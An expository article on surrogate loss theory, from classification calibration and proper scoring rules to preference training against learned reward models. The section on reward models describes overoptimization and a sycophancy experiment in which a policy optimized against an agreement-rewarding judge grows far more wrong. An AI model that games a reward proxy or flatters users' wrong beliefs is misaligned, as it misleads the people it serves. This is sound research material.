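# When optimizing a proxy recovers the intended objective: what surrogate loss theory says, from classification to learned reward models

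## Proxies, targets and the guarantee one would want

A surrogate loss is a quantity that a learning algorithm minimizes in place of the one its users care about. Most of machine learning relies on surrogates because the quantity of interest is often too hard to optimize or too expensive to measure. Practitioners hope that doing well on the surrogate means doing well on the original, and in some settings a statistical theorem guarantees it. Such theorems were first proved for classification. The same question now arises for language models, which developers train to score well on a learned model of what people prefer.

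In spam filtering, each email has features x (its words, its sender, the number of links) and a label y, which is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The filter computes a score f(x) and flags the email if the score is positive. A loss is a number for how bad a single prediction is. The natural one here is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The risk is the expected loss over the distribution of emails. Under the 0–1 loss, the risk is the filter's error rate, which is the target objective.

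No filter can reach an error rate of zero if emails with identical features are sometimes spam and sometimes not. Suppose that 80% of the emails with a certain set of features are spam. The best policy is to flag them all, which is wrong 20% of the time. The Bayes risk is the lowest risk that any function of the features can reach, and a filter's excess risk is its risk minus the Bayes risk. On these emails, flagging has an excess risk of zero and letting them through has an excess risk of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

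Why not train the filter on its error rate directly? The derivative of the 0–1 loss is zero wherever it exists, as *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) points out, so a method that follows gradients has nothing to follow. Other methods do not escape the difficulty: according to Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, minimizing the number of errors on a sample is computationally intractable for many families of functions. So engineers train on something smoother. A common choice is the logistic loss,

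ln(1 + exp(−y·f(x))),

which is close to zero when the score is large and has the right sign, and which grows steadily as the score moves the wrong way. This is the surrogate loss. It has its own risk, its own minimum and its own excess risk. For the emails that are spam 80% of the time, the logistic risk is lowest at a score of ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. That score is positive, so the filter flags them, which is the right decision. A score of 3 also flags them, but it is overconfident and carries about 0.15 of excess logistic risk. A filter can therefore do badly on the surrogate and perfectly on the target. The worry is the reverse.

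The last piece is the model class, the set of functions the learner can output. For a simple filter, it might be all weighted sums of the features. Bartlett and colleagues separate the errors that come from the finite sample, the limited model class, and the use of a surrogate in place of the 0–1 loss. To isolate the effect of the surrogate, they work with true expectations and let the class contain all measurable functions. Below, excess risk compares a function's risk with the lowest risk achievable by any such function, unless the text names a model class.

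### The form of the guarantee

The guarantee one would want is an inequality:

excess target risk ≤ Γ(excess surrogate risk), where Γ(0) = 0 and Γ is continuous at zero.

Frongillo and Waggoner (2021), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses*, require the guarantee to hold for every data distribution and every function the learner might produce. They write ζ for Γ and "regret" for excess risk. A surrogate is consistent for a target if such a Γ exists, in which case driving the excess surrogate risk to zero also drives the excess target risk to zero.

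The shape of Γ determines how fast this happens, which consistency alone does not. Suppose the excess logistic risk shrinks like 1/n as the number n of training emails grows. If Γ(t) = √t, the inequality only ensures that the excess error rate shrinks like 1/√n. If Γ is linear, it ensures a rate of 1/n, up to a constant factor. For example, an excess surrogate risk of 0.0001 puts the error rate within 0.01 of the best possible under Γ(t) = √t, and within 0.0001 under Γ(t) = t. In most known bounds Γ is increasing and concave, as these two are. Concavity lets one prove the inequality for a single set of features at a time, then use Jensen's inequality to extend it to the average over all mail.

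The guarantee gets most of its strength from the continuity condition. Without it, we could set Γ(0) = 0 and Γ(t) = 1 for every t above zero. Since no error rate exceeds 1, the inequality would then hold for any surrogate whose exact minimizers make the right decisions, but it would tell us nothing useful away from those minimizers. Training on finite data with finite computing time generally ends near a minimizer, not at one.

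Khurana, Kimpara and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Conditions for Differentiable Surrogate Losses*, give an example with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which support vector machines use. The hinge risk is lowest at a score of exactly 1 for emails that are spam 80% of the time, and at −1 for emails that are spam 20% of the time. A filter that flags an email only if its score is at least 1 therefore makes the right decision at every exact minimizer. But if the 80% emails score 0.999, the excess hinge risk is only 0.0006, while the filter lets them through and has an excess error rate of 0.6. Moving the cutoff to zero fixes this, because any wrong decision on those emails then has an excess hinge risk of at least 0.6 as well.

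Some losses cannot be repaired this way. In another of their examples, a spam filter may also set an email aside for a person to look at, which counts as a quarter of an error. Setting it aside is the best choice whenever the probability of spam lies between 1/4 and 3/4. For all of those emails, the loss (1 − y·f(x))² + |f(x)| has its lowest risk at a score of exactly zero, so the rule "set aside at zero, otherwise go by the sign" is right at every exact minimizer. But a score of 0.001 has almost the same surrogate risk, and it makes the filter flag the email as spam. Khurana and colleagues show that no other rule for turning scores into decisions helps. One has to change the loss itself by smoothing out its kink at zero. Both examples lack a definite gap in surrogate risk between right and wrong decisions, which is the central property in the calibration theorems for classification.

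### Four ways it can fail

The loss may have the wrong minimizer. Suppose the engineers multiply the logistic loss on legitimate mail by ten, because losing a real email annoys people, while the error rate remains the target. The minimizing score is now positive only when the probability of spam exceeds 10/11. The emails that are spam 80% of the time go through, and more data only makes the filter surer of that choice. No Γ exists for such a pair. (If lost mail really is ten times as bad, then the fault lies with the target, and the weighted loss was right all along.)

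Even a good loss cannot help if the model class excludes the right answer. Suppose the word "invoice" is suspicious from a stranger and harmless from a colleague. A weighted sum of separate features cannot express this, so its excess logistic risk against all functions has a positive floor. If the floor is 0.04 and Γ(t) = √t, the guarantee cannot fall below 0.2, however much mail the engineers collect. One could compare the filter with the best weighted sum instead, but a theorem about all functions does not cover that comparison. In *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, Zhong (2025) calls classical consistency irrelevant for learning with a restricted class.

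The data may also differ from the conditions of use. The inequality holds for every distribution, but both sides must use the same one. A filter trained on a bank's mail may learn that "prescription" is a sign of spam. It will then fail in a hospital, even though its logistic risk on the bank's mail is excellent.

Finally, optimization may change the conditions. Spammers, for example, see which messages bounce and rewrite them. *"In vivo" spam filtering* treats this "arms race" as a separate cause of drift in the data, and predicts that spammers will eventually get around any new filter. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) simulates this with a filter trained on a logistic-type loss. Each simulated spammer edits a message to lower its spam score, but is penalized both for departing from the original message and for changing the current version. The filter therefore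 partly determines the mail it receives. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of such feedback, writes the distribution as D(θ), a function of the deployed model's parameters θ. A better sample of last year's mail would not have helped, because spammers wrote the relevant messages only after the filter went into use.

### Preference training

Language models involve a longer chain of proxies. A language model assigns a probability to each possible response y to a prompt, and in this setting researchers call it a policy, π. Training on preferences usually starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good human answers, called the reference policy, π_ref.

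*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the steps from there. Developers sample two or more responses to the same prompt, and people say which they prefer. In the survey's running example, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the person comparing the answers preferred the second. Developers then fit a reward model to many comparisons. The reward model is often a language model whose output layer has been replaced with a part that returns a single number. Training raises that number for preferred responses relative to rejected ones, usually using the Bradley–Terry model. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the policy to favour responses with a high reward. *Open Problems and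 Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that in practice developers repeat these steps or run them at the same time.

The target is the true reward, meaning how good the responses are by the standard of the people concerned. Liu and colleagues call the fitted reward model a "surrogate objective" for the policy, which matches the sense of "surrogate" used above.

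The last step does not simply maximize the reward r. For a fixed prompt, the standard objective is to choose the policy π that maximizes

E_{y∼π}[r(y)] − (1/β)·KL(π‖π_ref).

The second term is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y)·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference π_ref. It is zero if the two agree, positive otherwise, and infinite if π can produce a response that π_ref never would. Moving from a 50–50 split between two responses to a 90–10 split gives a divergence of about 0.37. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) say that penalizing this divergence keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and keeps the responses varied.

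This objective has an exact solution, and Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a proof that takes only a few lines. Since r(y) equals (1/β)·ln exp(β r(y)), the reward and the penalty combine into one sum:

(1/β)·Σ_y π(y)·ln[π_ref(y)·exp(β r(y)) / π(y)].

Let Z = Σ_y π_ref(y)·exp(β r(y)), and let π_r(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(β r(y))/Z, which is a probability distribution because Z makes it sum to one. Replacing the numerator inside the logarithm with Z·π_r(y) turns the objective into

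(1/β)·ln Z − (1/β)·KL(π‖π_r).

The policy appears only in the second term, and that term is largest, at zero, when π = π_r. So the unique solution is

π_r(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(β r(y)).

Any other policy π falls short of the optimum by exactly KL(π‖π_r)/β. Training only approximates π_r, but most of the theory assumes that training reaches it.

If one response has a reward one point higher than another, optimization multiplies the odds of the first over the second by e^β. At β = 0 the policy stays at the reference. As β grows, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses that the reference can produce at all. A larger β means more optimization pressure, here and in every later formula.

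Rafailov and colleagues, and most later papers on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), put β in front of the KL term, so their solution contains exp(r/β). Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so 0.1 in a DPO paper is 10 in the formulas above, and raising their β weakens the optimization. Some papers mix the two conventions. For example, *TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) puts β on the KL term but writes the solution with exp(βr).

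### The learned object is optimized again

In preference training, developers first fit a reward model and then optimize against its score, whereas only spammers optimize against the score of a trained spam filter. Fitting the reward model is an ordinary surrogate problem, with a loss on comparisons and a target of predicting preferences. The second optimization searches for responses that the reward model scores highly, whether or not those scores are accurate.

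Dandapanthula and colleagues use a stylized example to show that a surrogate can be accurate on a model's own responses and still produce mostly bad responses when optimized. The model almost always gives a good response, but gives a bad one with probability ε. The true reward is 0 for the good response and −1 for the bad one, while the surrogate assigns them 0 and γ > 0. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 1, the surrogate's mean squared error on the model's own responses is 0.04, and it would look nearly perfect on most small samples. By the exponential formula, optimizing against it makes 60% of the responses bad at β = 5 and 99.6% at β = 10.

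They also ran a version with a real language model, which answered trivia questions after the user had said they believed a wrong answer. Before optimization, the model was wrong on 3.1% of the questions. They then computed the exact optimized policy for a judge that rewarded agreement with the user, and at β = 4 the error rate rose to 37.7%. Because they had instructed the judge to reward agreement, the result doesn't measure how often real reward models go wrong in this way. It does show that the mechanism can operate at a moderate β even when the optimization is exact. A guarantee for preference training has to bound the reward model's error on the responses that the optimized policy will favour, and the comparisons may contain very few of those responses.

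## Classification with a convex loss

For two-class problems, Bartlett and colleagues proved that a short test determines whether a convex surrogate is consistent for the error rate, and they derived a formula for the best possible Γ for each loss that passes. Zhang (2004) had derived similar bounds two years earlier in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, when researchers mostly saw convex surrogates as a heuristic for avoiding an intractable computation.

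Each loss in this theory is a function φ(α) of the margin α = y·f(x), the product of the label and the score. The margin is positive when the decision is right. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−α)), the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − α), and the exponential loss, used by the boosting algorithm AdaBoost, is e^(−α).

### The price of a wrong sign

Take all emails with one particular set of features, and let η be the probability that such an email is spam. If the filter gives them the score α, the margin is α for the spam and −α for the rest, so the expected loss is

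C_η(α) = η·φ(α) + (1 − η)·φ(−α).

Two numbers summarize this function. H(η) is its lowest value over all scores. H⁻(η) is its lowest value over the scores that have the wrong sign or are zero, meaning those with α(2η − 1) ≤ 0. (If no score attains the lowest value, H and H⁻ are the limits that the scores approach.) Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if

H⁻(η) > H(η) for every η other than 1/2.

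The condition means that forcing the wrong decision makes the lowest achievable surrogate risk strictly higher. It does not apply at η = 1/2, where both decisions are equally good. For emails that are spam 80% of the time, the logistic loss has H = 0.500, at a score of 1.39, and H⁻ = ln 2 ≈ 0.693, at a score of zero, a gap of 0.193. The hinge loss has H = 0.4 and H⁻ = 1, a gap of 0.6.

The next step compares this gap with the damage that a wrong decision does to the error rate. Deciding against the more likely label raises the probability of an error by θ = |2η − 1|, which is 0.6 for the 80% emails. As a function of θ, the gap is

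ψ̃(θ) = H⁻((1 + θ)/2) − H((1 + θ)/2).

The ψ-transform of the loss, ψ, is the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds ψ̃. The two are equal for every calibrated convex loss. They can differ for other losses because a filter receives a mixture of emails, and a mixture can have a lower excess surrogate risk than emails of a single kind with the same excess error rate. Bartlett and colleagues show this with a discontinuous loss. Suppose the filter misclassifies every email. If every email has θ = 1/3, the excess error rate is 1/3 and the excess surrogate risk is at least 4/3. If instead the label is certain for a third of the emails and a coin flip for the rest, the excess error rate is also 1/3, but the excess surrogate risk can be as low as 1. Using the largest convex function below ψ̃ accounts for all such mixtures.

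### The inequality and its proof

Let R(f) be the error rate of a filter f and R* the Bayes risk. Let R_φ(f) be the surrogate risk and R_φ* its lowest value over all functions. The theorem states that, for every nonnegative loss, every distribution and every f,

ψ(R(f) − R*) ≤ R_φ(f) − R_φ*.

For a calibrated loss, ψ is invertible on [0, 1], and its inverse is the Γ from the previous section.

The proof needs one piece of notation. Let W equal 1 if the filter decides against the more likely label of an email and 0 otherwise. Each such decision adds θ to the probability of an error, so

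R(f) − R* = E[W·θ(X)].

Since ψ is convex, Jensen's inequality lets us move it inside the average:

ψ(R(f) − R*) ≤ E[ψ(W·θ(X))].

W is either 0 or 1, and ψ(0) = 0, so the right-hand side equals E[W·ψ(θ(X))]. Replacing ψ with the larger function ψ̃ gives

E[W·ψ(θ(X))] ≤ E[W·(H⁻(η(X)) − H(η(X)))].

Now compare this with the surrogate risk, one kind of email at a time. Where W = 1, the score has the wrong sign, so the expected loss there is at least H⁻. Where W = 0, the term inside the average is zero, and no score can have an expected loss below H. In both cases the term is at most C_η(f(x)) − H(η). Averaging over all mail gives

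E[C_η(X)(f(X)) − H(η(X))] = R_φ(f) − R_φ*,

which completes the proof.

Without assumptions about the data, no bound can improve on ψ. For any θ between 0 and 1, Bartlett and colleagues construct a distribution and a filter with an excess error rate of exactly θ and an excess surrogate risk arbitrarily close to ψ(θ). Calibration is also necessary for consistency. If it fails, H⁻(η) = H(η) for some η other than 1/2. When all the mail has that η, scores with the wrong sign can bring the surrogate risk arbitrarily close to its minimum while the decisions stay wrong.

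Steinwart (2007) extended the construction to problems with more than two possible decisions. *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (Ávila Pires and Szepesvári, 2016) explains the central object, the maximum calibration function. Its value at ε is the smallest excess surrogate risk that a decision can have, under any label probabilities, if it is worse than the best decision by at least ε. The loss is calibrated exactly when this value is positive for every ε above zero. With two classes and a calibrated convex loss, the function is again ψ, and the minimum for a given ε is reached when the two labels have probabilities (1 + ε)/2 and (1 − ε)/2.

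### The test for convex losses

A convex φ is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero and φ′(0) < 0.

To see why the condition is enough, take η above 1/2. The slope of C_η at a score of zero is (2η − 1)·φ′(0), which is negative, so a small positive score beats zero. C_η is itself convex, so every negative score is at least as bad as zero. The best score with the wrong sign is therefore zero, where the expected loss is φ(0), and the formula for ψ becomes

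ψ(θ) = φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2).

Suppose that φ has a kink at zero, with a steeper slope on the left than on the right. If η is only slightly above 1/2, moving the score up from zero reduces the expected loss on spam along the shallow slope, but increases the expected loss on legitimate mail by more, along the steep slope. Moving the score down also raises the total risk. The risk is therefore lowest at exactly zero, where the score no longer shows which label is more likely.

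Minimizing the perceptron loss, max(0, −α), can produce a useless classifier. The loss is zero for a right decision and equals the size of the score for a wrong one. A filter that gives every email a score of zero therefore has a perceptron risk of zero, the lowest possible, on any data. If the filter lets mail with a score of zero through, it misses all the spam. Ruling out a score of exactly zero does not help, because dividing every score by a million divides the risk by a million without changing any decision. Even a filter that gets every email wrong can have a perceptron risk arbitrarily close to zero.

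Bartlett and colleagues give a less obvious example, the loss that equals e^(−2α) for negative margins and e^(−α) for positive ones. It is strictly convex, decreases everywhere, and lies above the 0–1 loss, but its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero. As a result, the best score is zero for every email whose probability of being spam is between 1/3 and 2/3, so this loss does not distinguish a 40% chance of spam from a 60% chance.

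Every calibrated loss becomes an upper bound on the 0–1 loss when multiplied by a suitable constant, but some upper bounds are not calibrated. So, contrary to a common intuition, being an upper bound is not what makes a surrogate work. Even for a calibrated loss, the bound is a weak guarantee. On the 80% emails, the lowest hinge risk is 0.4, so the bound guarantees only that a filter that minimizes the hinge risk perfectly has an error rate of at most 40%. The theorem gives the true rate, 20%.

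The condition depends only on how the loss behaves at a margin of zero. The hinge loss therefore meets it despite having a kink at a margin of 1. The squared loss, (1 − α)², also meets it, even though it increases for margins above 1 and so penalizes correct classifications with large margins.

### Hinge, exponential and logistic loss

Let η = (1 + θ)/2, so that spam is the more likely label. For each of the three losses, we find H at this η and subtract it from φ(0).

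The expected hinge loss is linear for scores between −1 and 1, and its minimum is 2(1 − η) = 1 − θ, at a score of 1. Since φ(0) = 1, ψ(θ) = 1 − (1 − θ) = θ.

The expected exponential loss is lowest at a score of ½·ln(η/(1 − η)), where it equals 2√(η(1 − η)) = √(1 − θ²). The exponential loss also has φ(0) = 1, so ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²).

The expected logistic loss is lowest at ln(η/(1 − η)), and its value there is the entropy of the label, −η·ln η − (1 − η)·ln(1 − η). Subtracting this from φ(0) = ln 2 gives the formula in the table. (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, in *Large margin classifiers*, a shorter conference paper, list ψ(θ) = θ for a rescaled logistic loss. That must be a slip, because ψ(1) cannot exceed ln 2.)

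| Loss | φ(α) | ψ(θ) | Largest excess error rate if the excess surrogate risk is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − α) | θ | 0.02 |
| Squared | (1 − α)² | θ² | 0.14 |
| Exponential | e^(−α) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.20 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−α)) | ½[(1 + θ)·ln(1 + θ) + (1 − θ)·ln(1 − θ)] | 0.20 |

For the exponential and logistic losses, ψ(θ) is at least θ²/2, so if the excess surrogate risk is t, the excess error rate is at most √(2t), which is 0.2 when t = 0.02. If the best possible filter has a 5% error rate, the upper bound on the error rate at t = 0.02 is 7% for the hinge loss and 25% for the logistic loss. Lowering the logistic bound to 7% requires an excess logistic risk of about 0.0002.

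A simple example shows that the figure of 0.2 does not come from a loose proof. Suppose every email is spam with probability 0.6, and the filter scores them all just below zero. Its excess error rate is 0.2, but its excess logistic risk is only about 0.0201. Its excess hinge risk is 0.2. Multiplying a loss by a constant changes its excess risk but not the decisions, so comparing 0.02 on one loss's scale with 0.02 on another's is partly arbitrary. However, rescaling cannot turn the square-root bound for logistic loss into a linear bound like the one for hinge loss.

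Zhang's earlier theorem gives these bounds. If constants c and s ≥ 1 satisfy |η − 1/2|^s ≤ c^s·(C_η(0) − H(η)) for every η, then the excess error rate is at most 2c·t^(1/s). Setting s = 1 and c = 1/2 gives the hinge bound, and setting s = 2 and c = 1/√2 gives √(2t). Bartlett and colleagues replaced the power law with the exact function, dropped the convexity requirement and proved that the resulting bound is the best possible.

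### When few emails are close calls

The worst case for the logistic loss consists of emails close to 50–50, where a wrong decision adds almost nothing to the surrogate risk. Many real problems have few such cases. Suppose that every email is either at least 80% or at most 20% likely to be spam, so that θ is never below 0.6. Because ψ is convex and ψ(0) = 0, the ratio ψ(θ)/θ never decreases as θ grows. Every wrong decision therefore adds at least ψ(0.6)/0.6 = 0.193/0.6 as much to the excess surrogate risk as to the excess error rate. This gives a linear bound, with the excess error rate at most 3.1 times the excess logistic risk. An excess logistic risk of 0.02 now guarantees an excess error rate of at most about 0.06, instead of 0.2.

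Mammen and Tsybakov (1999) introduced a condition that covers the ground between this case and no assumption at all. A distribution has noise exponent a, between 0 and 1, if for some constant c every filter f satisfies

P(f decides against the more likely label) ≤ c·(R(f) − R*)^a.

With a = 0 the condition is empty. With a = 1 it says that θ never falls below a fixed positive level, except for exact coin flips. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the inequality then sharpens to

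c·(R(f) − R*)^a · ψ((R(f) − R*)^(1−a)/(2c)) ≤ R_φ(f) − R_φ*,

for a suitable c. They split the emails at a threshold. Those nearer to 50–50 than the threshold add little to the error rate, because each mistake is cheap and the condition limits the number of mistakes. For the others, the linear argument of the last paragraph applies. The threshold that balances the two parts gives the formula.

If ψ behaves like θ², the excess error rate shrinks like t^(1/(2−a)), which ranges from a square-root rate at a = 0 to a linear rate at a = 1. For example, if the share of emails within ε of 50–50 is at most proportional to ε, then a = 1/2 and the rate is t^(2/3). The engineers benefit without knowing a or changing the training. The hinge loss's rate does not improve, because its bound is already linear.

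### Curvature and the square root

Why do the logistic, exponential and squared losses all have a square root? Suppose φ is twice differentiable and θ is small. Near a score of zero,

C_η(α) ≈ φ(0) + θ·φ′(0)·α + ½·φ″(0)·α².

The downward slope at zero is proportional to θ. The curvature ends the descent after a distance that is also proportional to θ. The total drop is the gap between the best wrong score and the best score, so

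ψ(θ) ≈ θ²·φ′(0)²/(2φ″(0)).

This gives θ²/2 for the logistic and exponential losses and θ² for the squared loss, matching the table. The hinge loss has no curvature between −1 and 1, so the descent continues to a score of 1 however small θ is, and the drop is θ.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, turned this sketch into a theorem. If φ is convex and twice continuously differentiable, with φ′(0) < 0 and φ″(0) > 0, then for small θ its ψ lies between two positive multiples of θ². Frongillo and Waggoner had already shown, under stronger conditions, that the rate could be no better than a square root. They had also shown that consistent piecewise-linear losses have a linear rate. Mao and colleagues also prove the square-root rate for the softmax cross-entropy loss, which is usually used to train neural networks to pick one of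 many classes.

The hinge loss isn't necessarily the better choice, because the surrogate risk may fall at different speeds for different losses. Bartlett and colleagues ran simulations with the family φ_p(α) = constant − 2α + |α|^p, which is flatter around zero for larger p. In the bound on the error rate, the excess surrogate risk t has exponent (p − 1)/p, which is 0.5 for p = 2 and about 0.71 for p = 3.5. But their theory predicts that the excess surrogate risk within the model class falls like 1/n for p = 2 and only like n^(−0.7) for p = 3.5. In samples of 10 to 10,000 points, the simulations matched this prediction very closely for p = 2 and less closely for p = 3.5. If the model class contains the best function, multiplying the exponents gives a guarantee of n^(−1/2) for both losses, because the flatter loss converts better but its surrogate risk falls more slowly. When no email is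 close to 50–50, the conversion is linear for both losses, so the more curved one, p = 2, has the better guarantee.

Optimization involves a similar trade. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, note that gradient methods get within about 1/T of the minimum after T steps on a smooth loss, and only within 1/√T on the hinge loss. Passing 1/T through a square root gives 1/√T again. Their aim is a loss that keeps both advantages. They take a straight line of slope −1 for margins between −1 and 1 and attach shifted, rescaled pieces of a smooth loss at both ends. With the logistic loss as the smooth part, the result is

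- 1 − α + 2·ln 2, for α between −1 and 1;
- 2·ln(1 + e^(1−α)), for α above 1;
- 2 + 2·ln(1 + e^(−1−α)), for α below −1.

The slopes match at the joints, so the loss is differentiable everywhere, although its second derivative jumps there. Between −1 and 1 the expected loss is C_η(0) − θα. At a score of 1 it has dropped by θ, so ψ(θ) ≥ θ, and the excess error rate never exceeds the excess surrogate risk. This does not contradict the square-root theorem, which requires φ″(0) > 0, whereas here the second derivative at zero is zero. (Mohri and Zhong attribute the slow rate of the logistic loss to "vanishing curvature" near the origin. By the expansion above it is the other way round: the curvature is what makes the rate slow.)

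If the straight part runs from −τ to τ, the guarantee becomes t/τ, so with τ = 0.1 an excess surrogate risk of 0.02 again allows an excess error rate of 0.2. Mohri and Zhong computed exact excess risks for a single kind of email with a probability of spam slightly above 1/2. The relation between the two excess risks was linear for τ between 0.1 and 5, and for τ = 0.00001 the curve coincided with that of the logistic loss.

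Mohri and Zhong describe their losses as the first explicit smooth ones with a linear bound. That claim is too strong for two classes, because Bartlett and colleagues had already included an example, the loss behind Marron and Todd's (2002) distance-weighted discrimination. This loss is linear for margins α below γ and equals 1/α above it. It is convex and differentiable, and it keeps the excess error rate within γ times the excess surrogate risk. The newer work adds a general recipe and extends it to many classes and to outputs such as sequences of tags. On CIFAR-10 images with corrupted labels, Mohri and Zhong report a 2.6% improvement over cross-entropy.

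### What the theorem assumes

The proof sets R_φ* equal to the average of H(η(X)), which assumes that training can pick the best score for each kind of email separately. A limited model class can make this impossible, as in the "invoice" example.

Both sides of the bound also average over the same mail. Suppose the mix of emails changes after training, but emails with the same features remain spam equally often and no kind of email becomes more than ten times as common. The proof then shows that the excess surrogate risk grows at most tenfold, since it is an average of nonnegative terms. An excess hinge risk of 0.02 before the change would still guarantee an excess error rate of at most 0.2 after it. No such factor exists if the new mail includes a kind of email absent from the training mail, or if the same features come to mean something else, as "prescription" does in the hospital.

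The remaining assumption is that the decision is only the sign of a score, which allows just two classes. With three classes, a natural extension of the hinge loss fails. Suppose a program sorts mail into three folders by giving each a score, with the scores summing to zero, and the loss is max(0, 1 − s), where s is the score of the correct folder. If the folders have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the scores that minimize the expected loss are 1, 1 and −2. As Ávila Pires and Szepesvári explain, minimizing this loss identifies the least likely class but not the most likely one.

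Even with two classes, a user may want more than the sign of the score. Suppose the filter should delete an email only if it is more than 95% likely to be spam. The best hinge score is 1 whether an email is 51% or 99% likely to be spam, so no cutoff can separate the two. The best logistic score is ln(η/(1 − η)), where η is the probability of spam. It exceeds 2.94 exactly when η exceeds 0.95, so a perfectly trained filter could use 2.94 as its cutoff. The bound on the error rate gives no guarantee for an imperfect filter at this cutoff, because it applies only to a cutoff of zero.

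## Scoring rules for probability forecasts

A filter that deletes an email only when it is more than 95% likely to be spam has to estimate that probability. A language model likewise needs to estimate the probability that its answer is correct if users want to know how far to trust it. The target is the true probability p of an event, given what the forecaster knows. The forecaster states a probability q, and we then observe whether the event happens, but never p itself. A scoring rule assigns a number to q and the outcome. In this section the number is a loss, so lower is better, though many authors use the opposite sign.

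If the loss is ℓ₁(q) when the event happens and ℓ₀(q) when it does not, the expected loss is

L(p, q) = p·ℓ₁(q) + (1 − p)·ℓ₀(q).

The rule is proper if reporting q = p always minimizes the expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. Under a proper rule, in the words of *Proper local scoring rules* (2011), "honesty is the best policy". The Brier score is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. Its expected value is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest only at q = p. The log score, which is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not, is also strictly proper.

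Absolute error is not proper, although it looks just as reasonable. The loss is 1 − q if the event happens and q otherwise, so the expected loss is p + q(1 − 2p). This is linear in q, so when p = 0.8 the best report is 1. A forecaster minimizing this loss should report certainty about any event more likely than not. The 0–1 loss, which depends only on whether q is on the right side of 1/2, is proper but not strictly proper, because at p = 0.8 a report of 0.51 has the same expected loss as a report of 0.8.

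### The curve behind a proper score

Let H(p) be the lowest expected loss when the true probability is p. Savage (1971) showed that H determines the whole scoring rule, and *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2018) builds its theory on his result.

Fix a report q and let p vary. The expected loss is then a straight line, running from ℓ₀(q) at p = 0 to ℓ₁(q) at p = 1. Under a proper rule this line never goes below H, and it touches H at p = q. A curve that bounds a family of lines from below in this way is concave, and each line is a tangent to it. So, where H has a slope,

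L(p, q) = H(q) + (p − q)·H′(q).

Conversely, any concave curve defines a proper rule. Take the curve's tangent at q, and use the tangent's heights at 0 and 1 as the losses for the two outcomes. The rule is proper because a tangent to a concave curve never passes below it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the same construction with a convex curve and a score that the forecaster wants to raise. The rule is strictly proper exactly when the curve has no straight stretches, which *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (2024) proves for any finite number of outcomes. With more than two outcomes, a tangent plane replaces the tangent line. Tan and Zhang (2020), in *On Loss Functions and Regret Bounds for Multi-category Classification*, credit this general form to Savage and to Gneiting and Raftery (2007).

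The cost of misreporting is the gap between the tangent and the curve:

L(p, q) − H(p) = H(q) + (p − q)·H′(q) − H(p).

This gap is the Bregman divergence of the convex function −H. For the Brier score, H(p) = p(1 − p) and the gap is (q − p)². For the log score, H is the entropy and the gap is the KL divergence of the true distribution from the stated one. The two gaps differ most when the stated probability is near 0 or 1. When p = 0.8, a report of 0.99 raises the expected Brier score by 0.036 and the expected log score by 0.43, and a report of 1 makes the expected log score infinite.

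### From forecasts to decisions

Suppose someone acts on the forecast by predicting the event whenever q exceeds 1/2. If p and q lie on the same side of 1/2, the decision is right. If they do not, 1/2 lies between them, and the wrong decision raises the probability of an error by |2p − 1| = 2|p − 1/2|, which is at most 2|q − p|. Averaging over cases and applying Jensen's inequality gives

excess error rate ≤ 2·E|q − p| ≤ 2·√(excess Brier risk).

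An excess Brier risk of 0.0001 therefore keeps the error rate within 0.02 of the best possible. This is the ψ-transform bound for the squared loss, rescaled because setting f = 2q − 1 makes the squared loss four times the Brier score.

The same argument works for other thresholds. Suppose a false alarm has loss c and a missed event has loss 1 − c, so acting is worthwhile exactly when p > c. If the forecast q is on the wrong side of c, the expected loss rises by |p − c|, which is at most |q − p|. A good forecast therefore serves every user, whatever their threshold. This gives the imperfect filter that deletes at 95% a guarantee, but a weak one. At c = 0.95, the loss from letting a spam email through is only 0.05, so an excess Brier risk of 0.0004 allows an average excess loss of 0.02 per email, which is 40% of the loss from a missed spam.

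Reid and Williamson's representation shows where a score puts its emphasis. Every proper loss is a weighted average of these threshold losses, with weight w(c) = −H″(c) on the threshold c. The cost of misreporting is

∫ |p − c|·w(c) dc, taken over the thresholds c between p and q.

The score penalizes the forecaster for every user whom the report would mislead. The Brier score gives every threshold c a weight of 2. The log score's weight is 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at c = 1/2 and about 21 at c = 0.95. This makes the log score the more natural choice for a filter that deletes mail, since such a filter needs a high threshold.

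### What a score can elicit

A forecast can also report a quantity other than a probability. A courier might want the mean delivery time of a parcel, or the median, which is the time by which half of such parcels arrive. Reporting the mean minimizes expected squared error, and reporting the median minimizes expected absolute error. This explains the problem with absolute error above, since the median of a yes-or-no outcome is 0 or 1 unless both outcomes are equally likely. Statisticians call a property of a distribution elicitable if there is some loss whose expected value is minimized only by reporting that property.

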